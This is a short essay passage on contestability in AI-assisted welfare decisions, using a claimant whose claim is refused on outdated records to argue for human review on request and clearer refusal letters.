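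Crick emphasises contestability. The person affected needs to know that AI influenced the decision, understand enough to challenge it and have somewhere effective to take the challenge. Suppose a claimant lost her partner's income when he moved out last week. The model correctly applies the rules to last month's records and refuses her claim. An official who checked the same records would agree, but one who spoke to her would learn that her partner had left.

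These are good reasons to let people reach an official who will listen and can change the outcome. They are weaker reasons for having someone check every file, because a claimant who never hears about a 30-second check gets no chance to explain herself. A right to review on request would serve her better and take less of the agency's time. That right alone would not satisfy Green, since most people harmed by a flawed model might never ask for a review.

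In a survey by the Dutch regulator, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. The agency could help by printing on every refusal letter the income figure the model used and the phone number of an official who can overturn the refusal.
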